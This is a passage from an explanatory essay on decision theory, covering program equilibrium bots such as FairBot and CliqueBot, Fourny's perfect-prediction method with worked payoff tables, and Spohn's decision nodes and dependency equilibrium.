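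If Norman has already submitted a FairBot, Mary can list how it will respond to each program without considering her utilities, though they still matter when she decides which program to submit. The FairBot cooperates with a FairBot or a CooperateBot and defects against a DefectBot. Her problem has full separation because she is choosing a program and Norman's program responds only to code. She loses this separation if Norman looks at her utilities before deciding what to submit.

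FairBot's best-known weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot. It can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 5, whereas a selfish TDT agent would defect and get 6.

Programs can also enforce cooperation without proving anything about each other. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other, as Fourny (2017) explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*. Each program checks whether the other is identical to itself. If it is, both carry out an agreed plan, and if not, each punishes the other. CliqueBot works this way. An extra space in one of the programs could make a literal comparison fail, whereas two FairBots can cooperate even if their code has little in common.

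A larger problem with program equilibrium is that it allows too many outcomes. Programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and the unequal deal in which Mary averages 3.1 and Norman 3.6 all qualify. The players' payoffs determine which deals programs could enforce, but someone still has to choose one.

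### Fourny's extension of superrationality

Hofstadter's superrational players can rule out every outcome in which they choose differently, but only because their game is symmetric. Fourny's method does without symmetry, and it needs no code or graph, only the table of payoffs. He assumes that all the players are rational and correctly predict one another, and that this would still be true if any of them had chosen differently. No player may be indifferent between two outcomes, and nobody may choose at random. The method has three steps:

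1. For each of a player's choices, find the worst payoff it could lead to. The highest of these is the player's guarantee.
2. Cross out every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee.
3. Recalculate the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes, and repeat until one outcome or none is left.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This guarantee rules out the two outcomes in which one player cooperates alone and gets 0. Cooperating can now lead only to 5 and defecting only to 1, so the guarantee rises to 5. This rules out mutual defection, which gives each player only 1, and leaves only mutual cooperation.

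In the second round, a player who considers cooperating thinks, "If I had cooperated, I would have been acting rationally, so I couldn't have been about to get 0." Drescher's agent made the same kind of inference about action 6 and contradicted a payoff it had been given. Fourny's players don't contradict anything, because the table doesn't specify what the other player would have done. But surgery excludes such inferences, so someone who accepts TDT's reasons for surgery would need a separate reason to accept Fourny's assumption.

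The method is more interesting when the players have different payoffs. In one of Fourny's games, which we can give to Mary and Norman, Mary chooses the row and Norman the column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The worst payoffs from Mary's three rows are 1, 0 and 5, so her guarantee is 5. The worst from Norman's columns are 0, 2 and 3, so his is 3. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much:

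| Outcome | Mary | Norman |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 8 |
| Bottom centre | 8 | 5 |
| Bottom right | 5 | 6 |

Mary can now count on 6 from the top row but only 5 from the bottom row, so her guarantee rises to 6. Norman can count on 8 from the left column, 5 from the centre and 6 from the right, so his guarantee rises to 8. Only the top-left outcome gives Mary at least 6 and Norman at least 8.

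A CDT agent in Mary's place would choose the bottom row, which gives her a higher payoff than the top row whatever Norman does. Norman's best response to the bottom row is the right column, so they would get 5 and 6, compared with 6 and 8 under Fourny's method.

Now suppose that the value of the top-left outcome to Mary falls from 6 to 4.5. Her first guarantee is still 5, so top left is crossed out in the first round, leaving bottom centre and bottom right. Norman's guarantee is then 6, from the right column, which leaves only bottom right. He switches from left to right, although none of his own payoffs have changed. Predicting his choice therefore requires knowing Mary's utility function as well as his.

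Fourny's method uses only the order of the payoffs, not the size of the gaps between them. Lowering Mary's utility for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 5 to 2 therefore doesn't change the result, because she still ranks the four outcomes the same way. This is useful for anyone who doesn't trust precise utilities, but it also means the method can't represent a match probability or an agent that is only fairly sure the other player can predict it.

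The method leaves at most one outcome, and if it leaves one, no other would be better for one player without being worse for another. In Chicken, it leaves none. Each driver can at first guarantee 1 by swerving, which rules out the crash. Daring can then lead only to 5, so each driver's guarantee rises to 5, and no outcome gives both of them that much. Under Hofstadter's rule, both drivers would swerve. The method also leaves no outcome in the ten-dollar game if the players must ask for whole numbers from 1 to 9 and a little random noise breaks the ties. In a computer search of 12 million three-by-three games, about 9 million had a solution, so the method settles many asymmetric games.

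### Spohn's decisions as common causes

Spohn explains dependence with a physical cause instead of a logical one. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers you 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A machine reads your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will either have earned the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Because you know this in advance, it seems hard to form the intention.

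Spohn's solution is to give the decision its own node, separate from the act. If someone firmly decides to drink before midnight, their state of mind causes both the machine's reading and the drinking the next day. They should decide to drink, because 10,000 dollars is worth a few hours of illness, and then drink without reconsidering. Spohn thinks a rational person in Newcomb's problem was committed to taking one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

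Spohn's node looks like TDT's logical node, but it also includes the agent's desires. An arrow from it to another player's choice could mean that the other player responds to the agent's decision, its desires, or both. The bypass test depends on distinguishing these possibilities, so anyone applying it to one of Spohn's graphs would have to split the node first.

Spohn has proposed a solution for games called a dependency equilibrium. It assigns a probability to every combination of the players' choices, such that no player could expect more from a different choice, given what each choice would indicate about what the others do. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies if defecting would indicate that the other player defects too, because each player then expects 5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual defection also qualifies if the other player would defect in any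 case, since cooperating would then yield 0 instead of 1.

Both remain equilibria when mutual cooperation is worth only 2 to Mary. The payoffs exclude some possibilities, such as an equilibrium in which Norman is certain to cooperate and Mary is certain to defect, because Norman would get 0 and could be sure of at least 1 by defecting. But the payoffs don't determine which of the remaining sets of probabilities describes the actual players.
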